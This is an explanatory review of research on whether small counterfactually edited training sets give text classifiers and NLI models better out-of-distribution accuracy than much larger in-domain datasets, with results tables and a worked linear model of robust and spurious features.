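# Quantity versus quality in training data for out-of-distribution robustness

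## What the claim says

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Training on more examples usually makes it more accurate on test data from the same source, but the benefit is much less certain on data from elsewhere. One line of research has therefore pursued the idea that a small set of edited examples can make a classifier more accurate on unfamiliar data than a far larger set of ordinary examples from one source. Researchers call accuracy that holds up on unfamiliar data robustness.

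In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained simple word-counting classifiers on about 1,700 IMDb film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, then looked at which words carried the most weight. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of an unfavourable review and "romantic" among the strongest signs of a favourable one. Both words describe a film's type, not its quality. They worked as predictors only because, in that collection, reviews that mentioned horror, for example, were more often unfavourable.

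The researchers then paid crowd workers to revise each review under three instructions: reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. In a review that mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 stars to 8. A worker who turns a hostile horror review into an admiring one can leave the word "horror" in place. When the training set includes both the original and the revision, the word appears once with each verdict, so it predicts neither.

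This should matter most outside film reviews. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that most consumer products don't belong to a film genre, while "excellent" and "awful" keep their meaning.

### The basic terms

A label is the correct answer attached to a training example. In-domain data come from the same source as the original training set, which for this classifier means more IMDb reviews. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that come from a different source than the model's training data or were built by a different procedure. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets for their OOD tests.

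The words "of the model under test" matter because the same test set can be OOD for one model and not for another. The revised film reviews are OOD for a model trained only on original reviews. They are in-distribution for a model trained on both originals and revisions, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. Comparing the two models on revised reviews therefore favors the second model in a way that comparing them on Yelp reviews does not.

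*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) defines a robust feature as a property of the input whose joint distribution with the label is the same in training and at test. A spurious feature also predicts the label in the training source, but its relation to the label can change in other sources. For example, the word "awful" is robust in this sense and "horror" is spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton rely on a causal definition, in which a feature is, roughly, spurious if changing it would not change the correct label.

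The two definitions usually pick out the same features, but not always. Suppose that angry customers on every website write in capital letters. Changing a review to lower case would not change its verdict, so capitals are spurious on the causal definition. But the correlation holds at every source, so a model that relied on it would lose no accuracy on an OOD test. For a claim about OOD accuracy, the relevant definition is the one based on stability across sources.

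A challenge set is a test designed to expose reliance on one spurious feature. For the classifier above, it could be a collection of enthusiastic horror reviews. High accuracy on that set is good evidence that the model no longer relies on one word, but weaker evidence that it will do well on Yelp reviews, which differ in many other ways too.

Augmentation means making new training examples by altering existing ones, called seed examples. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of ways to improve data for large language models, distinguishes augmentation, such as paraphrasing or editing a real example, from synthesis, in which a model produces text from scratch.

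Some augmentation keeps the label, such as paraphrasing or back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back to get a new wording. Other augmentation changes the label, as the film-review edits did. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) are seed examples together with minimally edited copies whose correct label is different. Joshi and He treat the two kinds of augmentation as remedies for opposite faults. Label-keeping examples correct a model that is too sensitive and switches its answer when only the wording has changed. If a model is not sensitive enough and keeps its answer when the meaning has changed, label-changing examples help.

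Fixing the "horror" problem calls for edits that change a review's label. A paraphrase of a negative horror review is still negative, and unless it happens to drop the word "horror", the word stays associated with negative labels.

### What "quality" can mean

People often sum up the idea as quality over quantity, but Wu finds no consensus definition of "quality". *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) reports more than 38 quality characteristics in existing evaluation frameworks, with definitions that vary between frameworks. Four meanings matter here, and an argument can switch between them without anyone noticing.

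"Quality" most often means correct labels. Wu observes that nearly all earlier studies use the word for correctness or cleanness. Builders of edited datasets do check for this. For example, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton inspected every revised review by hand and discarded roughly 2% of them.

Another sense of quality is information per example, or how much an example adds to what the model can learn from the rest of the set. Wu calls this "value" and defines it as the example's marginal contribution to the model's performance. A near-duplicate of another example has almost no value, even if its label is correct.

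Variety is the range of distinct patterns that the training set as a whole covers. Wu distinguishes it from correctness, contrasting accurate but uniform encyclopaedia text with wide-ranging web text that contains factual errors.

Finally, quality can mean closeness to the test. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines quality relative to a target task, so that a high-quality dataset lies entirely within the range of examples the task could produce. On that definition, a dataset's quality depends on the task, so a thousand flawless film reviews are excellent data for judging films but poor data for judging restaurants.

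A training set can be good in one of these senses and poor in another. Suppose the test consists of restaurant reviews and each training set holds a hundred reviews. One correctly labeled film review copied a hundred times has perfect labels, but the copies after the first add almost no information. A hundred different restaurant reviews, thirty of them labeled with the wrong verdict, are varied and close to the test but poorly labeled. Fifty horror-film reviews, plus a copy of each edited to reverse its verdict, have correct labels and a lot of information per example, because each pair isolates the words that carry the verdict. However, this set is narrow and far from the test data.

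Real edited data have the same lopsided profile. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares 8,300 CAD pairs with 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source. The task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. The ordinary pairs contained about 60,200 distinct four-word sequences and the CAD pairs about 42,500. Some loss of variety is inherent in the method, because minimal edits repeat most of the seed example.

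Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality mainly helps a model on data like its training data, while diversity mainly helps it on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *SPARQ* (2025) later gave this some experimental support by generating reasoning problems with one method and varying only the filter. Filtering for diversity alone gave OOD results comparable to filtering for both diversity and quality. On in-distribution tests, filtering for quality alone gave better results than filtering for diversity alone.

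If the pattern carries over to edited reviews and sentence pairs, correct labels are unlikely to produce an OOD gain, and any gain from CAD must come from the amount of information in each example, despite CAD's lower variety. The pattern may not carry over, because both works study synthetic data for large language models, which is a very different setting from classifiers trained on a few thousand edited texts.

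### A strong form and a weak form

Write *A* for an augmented set of *m* examples, counting seeds and edited copies together, and *B* for an unaugmented in-domain set of *n* examples. Train the same model once on each and measure accuracy on the same OOD test. Both forms of the claim assert that

accuracy after *A* > accuracy after *B*.

The weak form of the claim is that the augmented set beats an in-domain set of the same size (*n* = *m*). The strong form is that a small augmented set beats a far larger in-domain one (*n* is many times *m*). There is no agreed multiple at which "larger" becomes "far larger", so anyone reporting a result in favour of the strong form should give the ratio. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had 3,400 original and revised reviews and 19,000 originals, a ratio of about five and a half, but on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter they compared only sets of equal size, which tests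 the weak form.

If one edited example improves accuracy on the OOD test as much as two ordinary ones, the weak form is true. A training set with five times as many ordinary examples would still do better. The strong form also requires OOD accuracy to level off or fall as the in-domain set grows, at a level the augmented set has already passed. This is plausible when the extra examples all contain the same spurious feature, as when more IMDb reviews reinforce an association between horror and negative sentiment.

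If the strong form holds, the weak one usually does too, since a set that beats 19,000 examples should also beat 3,400. The exception is when extra in-domain data hurt performance on the OOD test. When Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton raised the number of original reviews from 3,400 to 19,000, their naive Bayes classifier dropped from 48.2% to 42.8% on revised reviews, though their other classifiers improved.

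Neither form of the claim is about accuracy on in-domain tests, where a larger in-domain training set normally does better. But in-domain and OOD accuracy tend to rise and fall together, so some researchers credit a method only with effective robustness, which is the OOD accuracy above what a model's in-domain accuracy would predict.

### Replacing a large dataset and adding to it

The comparisons so far have treated the datasets as alternatives. Developers with 19,000 labelled reviews have no reason to throw them away, so they are more likely to ask whether a small edited set is worth adding.

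Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested both replacing and adding data. They replaced 19,000 originals with a training set of 3,400 originals and revisions. They also added some 1,700 revisions to the 19,000 originals, so that revisions made up about 8% of the total. Joshi and He used a design in between for a question-answering dataset, replacing some of the original questions with edited ones and keeping the total at 9,427.

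Improving a model by adding a small edited set to a large one is little evidence that the small set could replace the large one. The edited set may help a model that has learned mostly from the large set, yet be useless alone. Quantity and quality would then both be necessary, which is a sensible conclusion but differs from the claim. Adding examples also makes the training set bigger, so part of any gain may come from having more examples of any kind. Huang and colleagues, for instance, found that edited sentence pairs helped when added to the seed examples, but no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs did.

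Separating the effect of augmentation from everything that travels with it takes a comparison model, or control. Three kinds recur in the literature:

- A size-matched control trains on the same number of unaugmented examples.
- A cost-matched control trains on as many unaugmented examples as the same budget would buy.
- A source-matched control gets the same outside data or outside model that the augmentation drew on, without the augmentation.

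### The datasets

Much of the evidence on text comes from four collections.

- IMDb, or Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.
- SNLI, the Stanford corpus for NLI, has 570,000 sentence pairs, and *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) traces the first sentence of each pair to captions of photographs.
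- MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 433,000 pairs for the same task from ten genres of written and spoken English.
- BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer; the questions, according to *BoolQ* (2019), occurred naturally, and Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, later had crowd workers expand about 4,000 of them into 17,000.

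MNLI is the usual OOD test for a model trained on SNLI, but its division into "matched" and "mismatched" test examples can mislead. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that only five of MNLI's ten genres have training data, and that the matched examples come from those five and the mismatched examples from the other five. Only the mismatched examples are OOD for a model trained on MNLI, but both sets are OOD for a model trained only on SNLI's photo captions.

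## Small edited sets compared with large in-domain sets

The most direct evidence for the strong form comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who introduced the edited film reviews. They compared training on a few thousand original and edited texts with training on 19,000 film reviews and, for NLI, half a million sentence pairs. Models trained on the small sets did better on some tests. How strongly these results support the claim depends on how the researchers made the edits, because they made the test data the same way.

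### Making the edits

The researchers hired editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs there with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 contributed edits to the final datasets. In pilot runs, workers took roughly five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence for NLI. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 for checking a sentence pair, which worked out to about $7.80 an hour for revising reviews. The total cost was $10,778.14.

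For the film reviews, the researchers left out the longest fifth of IMDb's training reviews and drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them favourable. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers randomly kept one acceptable revision. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The positions the two workers edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic.

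An NLI pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. In one job, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. Three other workers then checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had 6,664 edited pairs, or about 8,300 with the originals.

### Results on revised texts

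The table gives percent accuracy for two of the study's five kinds of model. The support vector machine (SVM) assigns a weight to each word. Google trained BERT, a language model, on a large body of general text, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
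| 3,400 original and revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

On revised reviews, the SVM scored 26 points higher when trained on the 3,400 mixed examples than on the 19,000 originals, and BERT scored almost 7 points higher. The other three models also did better with the mixed set. On original reviews, both models in the table scored higher when trained on the large set, as expected in an in-domain test.

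For NLI the researchers report BERT's accuracy on revised premises and revised hypotheses separately.

| Training pairs | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

The large set here is 60 times the size of the small one, a much bigger gap than in the film review comparison, but training on the small set still gives higher accuracy on revised pairs, 67.1% to 64.3%. That lead is about 45 of 1,600 test pairs, which is not far beyond what chance could produce, and it comes entirely from the revised premises. On revised hypotheses, the large set leads by almost 5 points, probably because SNLI's workers also wrote hypotheses for given premises, which makes the revised hypotheses fairly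 similar to those in SNLI.

Revised premises, however, are harder for that model than ordinary unfamiliar data would be. The wording of SNLI's hypotheses often gives away the label, so a small neural network that saw only the hypotheses got 69% of the original pairs right. Editors rewrote each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the hypothesis unchanged. A model that reads only the hypothesis therefore gives the same answer for all three pairs. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised pairs, and if it was wrong, it is right for one of the two. Its accuracy on revised premises should therefore be half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%. The researchers measured 15.4%, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

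So the spurious feature is misleading on revised premises, and it lowers the accuracy of a model that learned it from half a million examples. Pooling the revised pairs with their originals would remove this disadvantage.

### Unfamiliar to only one of the models

Neither table settles the strong form, because the revised tests are OOD only for the models trained on originals. The researchers also trained each model on the 1,700 revised reviews alone, which is a good check on how much this matters. That set has no pairs, so a model can't learn from the contrast between a review and its edited copy. If "horror" goes with unfavourable verdicts in the originals, it will tend to go with favourable ones in the revisions, which reverses the association without removing it. Even so, BERT reached 90.8% on revised reviews, compared with 88.3% after training on 19,000 originals. The SVM reached 91.2%,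 compared with 60.9% after training on the originals. On original reviews, the BERT and SVM models trained on revisions reached only 80.4% and 58.3%.

A small training set from the test's own source can thus beat a set eleven times its size from another source, even without counterfactual pairs. The revisions also have a recognisable style, since BERT could tell them from original reviews 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the 95.1% in the first table must come from familiarity with the editors' work, but how much can't be determined from the study.

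Newer work has the same ambiguity. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that identify the opinion expressed about one aspect of a product or service. Adding edited examples to the training data raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test, but from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual test pairs, which more closely resemble the added data.

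*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tests models on counterfactuals written by people and calls them "out-of-distribution data". That is accurate for the baseline model, which trained only on original examples. The label is much less accurate for the models trained on machine-written counterfactuals, because they had already seen the same kind of alteration.

### Amazon, Yelp and Twitter

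Kaushik and colleagues' Amazon, Yelp and Twitter tests are fairer, because neither the film reviewers nor the editors wrote them. BERT trained on 3,400 original and revised film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon, 89.4% on Yelp and 82.9% on Twitter. It scored 80.0%, 85.3% and 79.3% when trained on 3,400 original reviews. Across five models and three tests, models trained on the edited set scored higher in 14 of 15 comparisons.

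This solidly supports the weak form. These comparisons don't include the 19,000 originals, but their results can be roughly estimated. Going from 3,400 to 19,000 originals raised BERT's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on both film-review tests. If accuracy had risen equally elsewhere, the large set would have scored about 83% on Amazon, 88% on Yelp and 82% on Twitter, slightly below the edited set each time. But the rise might not have been equal, and the edited set's predicted leads on Yelp and Twitter are only about a point.

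Later results with a stronger model make even the weak form seem less certain. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the same human edits to train RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and FineFood contains reviews of food products.

| Training data | Yelp | SST-2 | FineFood | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 94.85 | 79.41 | 95.24 | 73.04 |
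| Originals and human revisions | 92.16 | 88.65 | 94.26 | 80.66 |
| Originals and randomly altered copies | 95.28 | 89.73 | 95.40 | 81.24 |

The human revisions helped a great deal on SST-2 and tweets but slightly hurt performance on Yelp and FineFood, even though they doubled the training set. The first row, which Bae and colleagues label "full-data", uses all 1,707 seed reviews, so it also leaves out the 19,000 reviews.

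The last row does not fit well with the usual explanation of why such edits work. A program made those copies by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, deleting or swapping words, and it kept every label. Like paraphrases, such copies mostly leave "horror" associated with unfavourable reviews. Yet they did better than the human revisions on all four tests. On SST-2 and tweets, where the human revisions seemed most valuable, nearly any variation of the seed reviews may have been enough.

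On NLI, the human edits lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on a difficult part of MNLI by about 2 points. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that edited sentence pairs have no advantage over ordinary pairs when the datasets are the same size.

### Adding a few examples to a large set

The last row of the film-review table shows the results after Kaushik and colleagues added 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, and its accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2%.

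The 3,400-review set and the combined set both contain the 1,700 revisions, but the combined set has many more originals. Compared with the smaller set, training on the combined set lowered accuracy on revised reviews by 1.2 points for BERT and 11.1 points for the SVM. Revisions make up half of the smaller set but only 8% of the combined set, so spurious features regain some of their predictive value. The additional data improved both models' accuracy on original reviews.

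Much smaller additions can have a large effect if they target a specific fault. One such fault is predicting that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a template-generated challenge set that tests for this fault. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not imply "The actor saw the lawyer", but BERT fine-tuned on MNLI tends to predict that it does.

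Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, wrote a program that swaps the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. It turns "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labels the pair as non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to 297,000 ordinary ones. With the largest addition, accuracy on the HANS cases where shared words are misleading rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

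As a control, the researchers also added sentence pairs with the words in random order and a random label. These pairs didn't help, which fits this claim well, because they should have helped if any evidence that word order matters were enough. The improvement from the program's examples also extended to constructions that the program never produced. On sentences with relative clauses, for example, accuracy rose from 33% to 83%, so BERT had learned something more general than the constructions in those examples.

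However, accuracy fell on HANS cases where shared words do indicate entailment, and it reached only 13% on passive sentences. BERT got 53% of the HANS subject-object swaps right with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. Min and colleagues think that BERT had already learned a good deal of syntax from general text, but that MNLI contained too few examples to show that syntax mattered for this task. If so, the added pairs work by activating existing knowledge and could not replace either the general text or MNLI.

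### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A few challenge examples can also serve as a diagnostic. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models that did well on an ordinary test but badly on a challenge set, trained them briefly on a few examples from the challenge set, and retested them on both.

If fine-tuning on a few challenge examples makes the model do well on both the original and challenge test sets, the original training data lacked a kind of example that the model could easily learn from. This happened with a challenge set that adds the words "and true is true" to a hypothesis. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, closed over 90% of the gap between the two test scores for one of the models. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model. This happened with challenge examples containing spelling errors, even for a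 version of the model that read words letter by letter.

Sometimes the model improves on the challenge set but gets worse on the original test. The researchers take this as a sign that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because the challenge set has its own shortcuts. On a set meant to test numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. The model probably hadn't learned arithmetic, because a few simple rules could get more than 80% of the examples right. For instance, about 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral".

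Later studies repeatedly found this third result. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), where the premises are tables of facts, 100 to 300 edited examples raised accuracy on edited tests but lowered it on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) examines the concern that question-answering models overfit to peculiarities of the challenge set.

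Even the best outcome is weak evidence of general OOD accuracy, because the inoculated model has trained on examples from the same source as the challenge set. A model can learn to ignore the phrase "and true is true" without improving at anything else. The syntactic experiment is stronger evidence because HANS differs from the added pairs in both vocabulary and construction, but HANS still targets one known fault.

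### Tests that neither dataset resembles

Testing the strong form of the claim requires a small augmented set, a much larger in-domain set, and a test set made by neither procedure. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) came close to this design in *WANLI*. They first trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and selected the examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. For each one, they found four similar examples with the same label and had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write new pairs on the same pattern. They kept the half of the output on which the MNLI model's predictions were least stable. Two crowd workers then reviewed and labelled each remaining pair.

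The resulting training set had 103,000 examples, about a quarter of MNLI's size. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each set and on both together, then tested each version on eight independently built collections.

| Test | MNLI (393,000) | WANLI (103,000) | Both (496,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.47 | 72.73 | 71.64 |
| HANS | 78.08 | 89.28 | 82.00 |
| QNLI | 52.69 | 81.40 | 68.40 |
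| Winograd NLI | 56.09 | 67.28 | 60.05 |
| NQ-NLI | 62.34 | 64.18 | 63.21 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.37 | 41.12 | 36.78 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.29 | 70.13 | 70.79 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.68 | 85.19 | 70.81 |

The model trained on the smaller set scored higher on all eight tests, by margins from under 2 points to almost 29. Adding MNLI to the smaller set made the model worse on seven of the eight, as the strong form of the claim requires.

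Two of the tests favour WANLI somewhat. HANS targets shortcuts that models learn from MNLI, and people wrote Adversarial NLI to fool models trained partly on MNLI. But the largest gains are on QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, and on BIG-Bench NLI, so this advantage can't explain the whole result.

Still, WANLI is an imperfect example of the claim. GPT-3 wrote new pairs in the style of old ones, which is closer to synthesis than editing, and a set of 103,000 examples is small only compared with MNLI. The method also required MNLI, GPT-3, and two human judgments for each of nearly 119,000 candidates. The researchers say that separating the contributions of these steps would have cost too much. A gain from WANLI could therefore come from the choice of difficult seeds, from what GPT-3 had learned elsewhere, or from the human judgments.

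Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly left out the large in-domain set. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 examples and their machine-written counterfactuals with BERT trained on the same 500 examples alone. Because the augmented set is twice as large, this comparison can't properly test even the weaker claim that edited examples help more than an equal number of ordinary in-domain examples.

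In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues fine-tuned commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They then repeated the training with up to 15% of those pairs replaced by ones a language model had written, keeping the total the same. The "long" pairs below have a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depends on several parts of it. The researchers tested the models on eleven NLI datasets other than SNLI, divided into a harder and an easier group.

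| Training data | GPT-4o-mini, harder | GPT-4o-mini, easier | Gemini 2.0 Flash, harder | Gemini 2.0 Flash, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.75 | 83.03 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| 10,000 SNLI pairs | 59.62 | 79.63 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Some replaced with short, simple pairs | 58.81 | 83.29 | 64.40 | 83.63 |
| Some replaced with long, complex pairs | 60.87 | 82.24 | 68.72 | 83.53 |

Replacing the same number of SNLI pairs with other SNLI pairs did not help GPT-4o-mini, so the new pairs themselves made the difference. This supports the weak form, although the pairs are again new rather than edited. Much of their effect, however, was to limit the damage from training on SNLI. Both models did best on the harder tests with no fine-tuning (first row), and on the easier tests the new pairs only brought GPT-4o-mini back to where it had started.

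Stacey and colleagues report one comparison with a much larger set. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI pairs scored 59.62% on the harder tests, while DeBERTa-large, an older and smaller kind of model, scored 48.42% with the full 550,000. But the models differ in size and in how much general text they had learned from, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the 10,000 pairs. They don't report a run of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on all 550,000. They estimate that one run on 10,000 pairs costs about $5, so the full set would cost about $275 if the price rises in proportion.

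## Why an edited pair can teach what more examples cannot

Training on WANLI's 103,000 examples alone gave better results than training on them together with MNLI's 393,000, so adding data can hurt performance. Joshi and He analyse edited data with a simple statistical model in which this can happen. The case with one robust and one spurious feature can be worked out in a few lines.

### A label and two features

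Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features:

*r* = *y* + noise

*s* = *y* + noise

The two noise terms are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For film reviews, *r* might measure how much praise a review contains, and *s* how little its vocabulary resembles that of a horror review. Here *r* is robust and *s* is spurious, but nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

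Least-squares fitting picks the weights *a* and *b* that bring *ar* + *bs* as close as possible to *y*, as measured by the average squared error. The classifier then predicts the label from the sign of *ar* + *bs*. With unlimited data, the best weights solve two equations:

*a* · avg(*r*²) + *b* · avg(*rs*) = avg(*ry*)

*a* · avg(*rs*) + *b* · avg(*s*²) = avg(*sy*)

In ordinary data, *r*² and *s*² average 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), and the other three products average 1. The equations become 2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 1, so both weights are 1/3.

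Now suppose an editor makes a copy of every example with the opposite label, moving *r* two units towards the other label's average and leaving *s* unchanged. Each value of *s* then appears once with each label, so avg(*sy*) is zero. The average of *rs* is also zero, because its average over the copies cancels its average over the originals. The equations become 2*a* = 1 and 2*b* = 0, so *a* is 1/2 and *b* is 0. Joshi and He show that, with any number of features, the spurious ones drop out of the model even though the editor never changes them.

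The weights determine accuracy. For positive examples, *r* + *s* has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is above zero 92% of the time. On its own, *r* has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is above zero 84% of the time.

| Test source | Ordinary data, weights (1/3, 1/3) | Edited pairs, weights (1/2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 92% | 84% |
| *s* unrelated to the label | 76% | 84% |
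| *s* reversed | 50% | 84% |

More data from the training source would not raise the 50% in the last row. Weights of (1/3, 1/3) are correct for that source, and another million examples would only make the estimates more precise. The edited set, however, can be small. With 100 pairs, the weight on *s* is typically within about 0.04 of zero, and accuracy after a reversal almost always stays above 80%. In this model, then, these 200 examples beat any number of ordinary ones once *s* reverses, which is the strong form of the claim.

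A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern when the sign of a spurious feature flips between the training and test sources. The squared error of an ordinary least-squares fit is about 18 times as large at test as in training, whatever the sample size, while the ratio stays near 1 for a predictor that uses only the causal feature.

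The edits lower accuracy in the training source from 92% to 84% (first row) because they discard a feature that was informative there. If *s* keeps more than about 41% of its original strength in the new source, the model trained on ordinary data is still more accurate there. In the film-review experiments, the in-domain drop was much smaller, under 2 points for both the SVM and BERT at equal size, so spurious features probably matter less in those reviews than in the model.

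The balance between originals and edited copies also matters. If only 8% of the reviews are revisions, as in Kaushik and colleagues' combined training set, the model's weights are 0.39 for *r* and 0.25 for *s*, and its accuracy after a reversal is only 62%. Adding ordinary data to a balanced edited set therefore lowers accuracy on such a test. The SVM lost accuracy on revised reviews in much the same way, but BERT lost very little, so a linear model predicts BERT's behavior less well.

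An editor could get the same weights of (1/2, 0) by keeping the label and reversing *s*, but only if someone had already noticed that horror vocabulary is misleading. An editor who reverses the verdict only has to know what makes a review favourable, and the spurious features lose their correlation with the label even if no one has thought of them.

### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

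In their follow-up study, Kaushik and colleagues use a similar linear model to examine why a classifier gives weight to a spurious feature. They consider two accounts of where labels come from.

Under the causal interpretation, an annotator reads a review and labels it, so the words cause the label. A hidden common cause makes the robust and spurious features correlated, but only the robust feature affects the label. If the classifier measures the robust feature perfectly, least squares gives the spurious feature zero weight because it adds no further information about the label.

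This changes when the robust feature is measured with noise, because the spurious feature then helps the classifier estimate the robust feature's true value. If the measurement noise has variance *v*, and every coefficient and every other variance in their model is 1, the weights are 3/(3 + 2*v*) on the robust feature and *v*/(3 + 2*v*) on the spurious one. Without noise they are 1 and 0. At *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, at *v* = 3 they are equal, and as *v* grows without limit they approach 0 and 0.5. Adding noise to the spurious feature shifts weight back to the robust one, provided that the robust feature was already noisy.

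Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on a finite sample represents meaning imperfectly, and that this has a similar effect to noise, even though the words of a review contain no measurement error.

In an anticausal model like Joshi and He's, the reviewer's opinion causes some of the words in a review, and other attributes, such as the film's genre, cause others. Opinion and genre are correlated, and words of praise reveal the opinion only imperfectly, so genre words add information about the opinion even if the classifier measures everything without error.

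Editing breaks the link under both the causal and anticausal readings. Under the causal reading, the editor sets the robust feature by hand. Under the anticausal reading, the editor in effect sets the opinion and writes the review that would have followed from it, leaving everything else unchanged.

The two readings differ on whether more ordinary data could ever match edited data, although the paper does not make this explicit. If the problem is an imperfect representation, more in-domain data may improve it and so reduce the weight on spurious features, but no amount will help if the problem is that the text expresses opinions imperfectly. In the film-review experiments, adding original reviews raised accuracy on revised ones somewhat, but the SVM still did far worse than when it was trained on the edited set.

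### Replacing words with noise

Kaushik and colleagues could test a prediction of the linear model. If the words that editors changed correspond to the robust feature, replacing those words with random ones should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and reduce its accuracy most on unfamiliar data. Replacing all the other words should reduce in-domain accuracy but do less damage on unfamiliar data, where it might even help.

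They took the 1,700 original film reviews, replaced 10% to 100% of the words in one of the two groups with random vocabulary, and trained on the result. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The table shows percent accuracy with none or all of a group's words replaced.

| Model | Words replaced | IMDb | Revised IMDb | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
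| SVM | Edited words | 76.7 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | All other words | 78.0 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited words | 69.0 | 31.8 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | All other words | 71.3 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

For the SVM, the prediction holds very well. On IMDb, the two kinds of damage lowered its accuracy by about the same amount, 11 and 10 points, so it could learn roughly as much about IMDb from either group of words. On Yelp, losing the edited words lowered its accuracy by 28.7 points according to the paper's text (28.4 by its table), while losing everything else raised it by 1.5. With the edited words gone, the SVM had only spurious features to learn from. In the revised reviews those features point to the wrong verdict, which is why its accuracy there was 17.1%, far below guessing.

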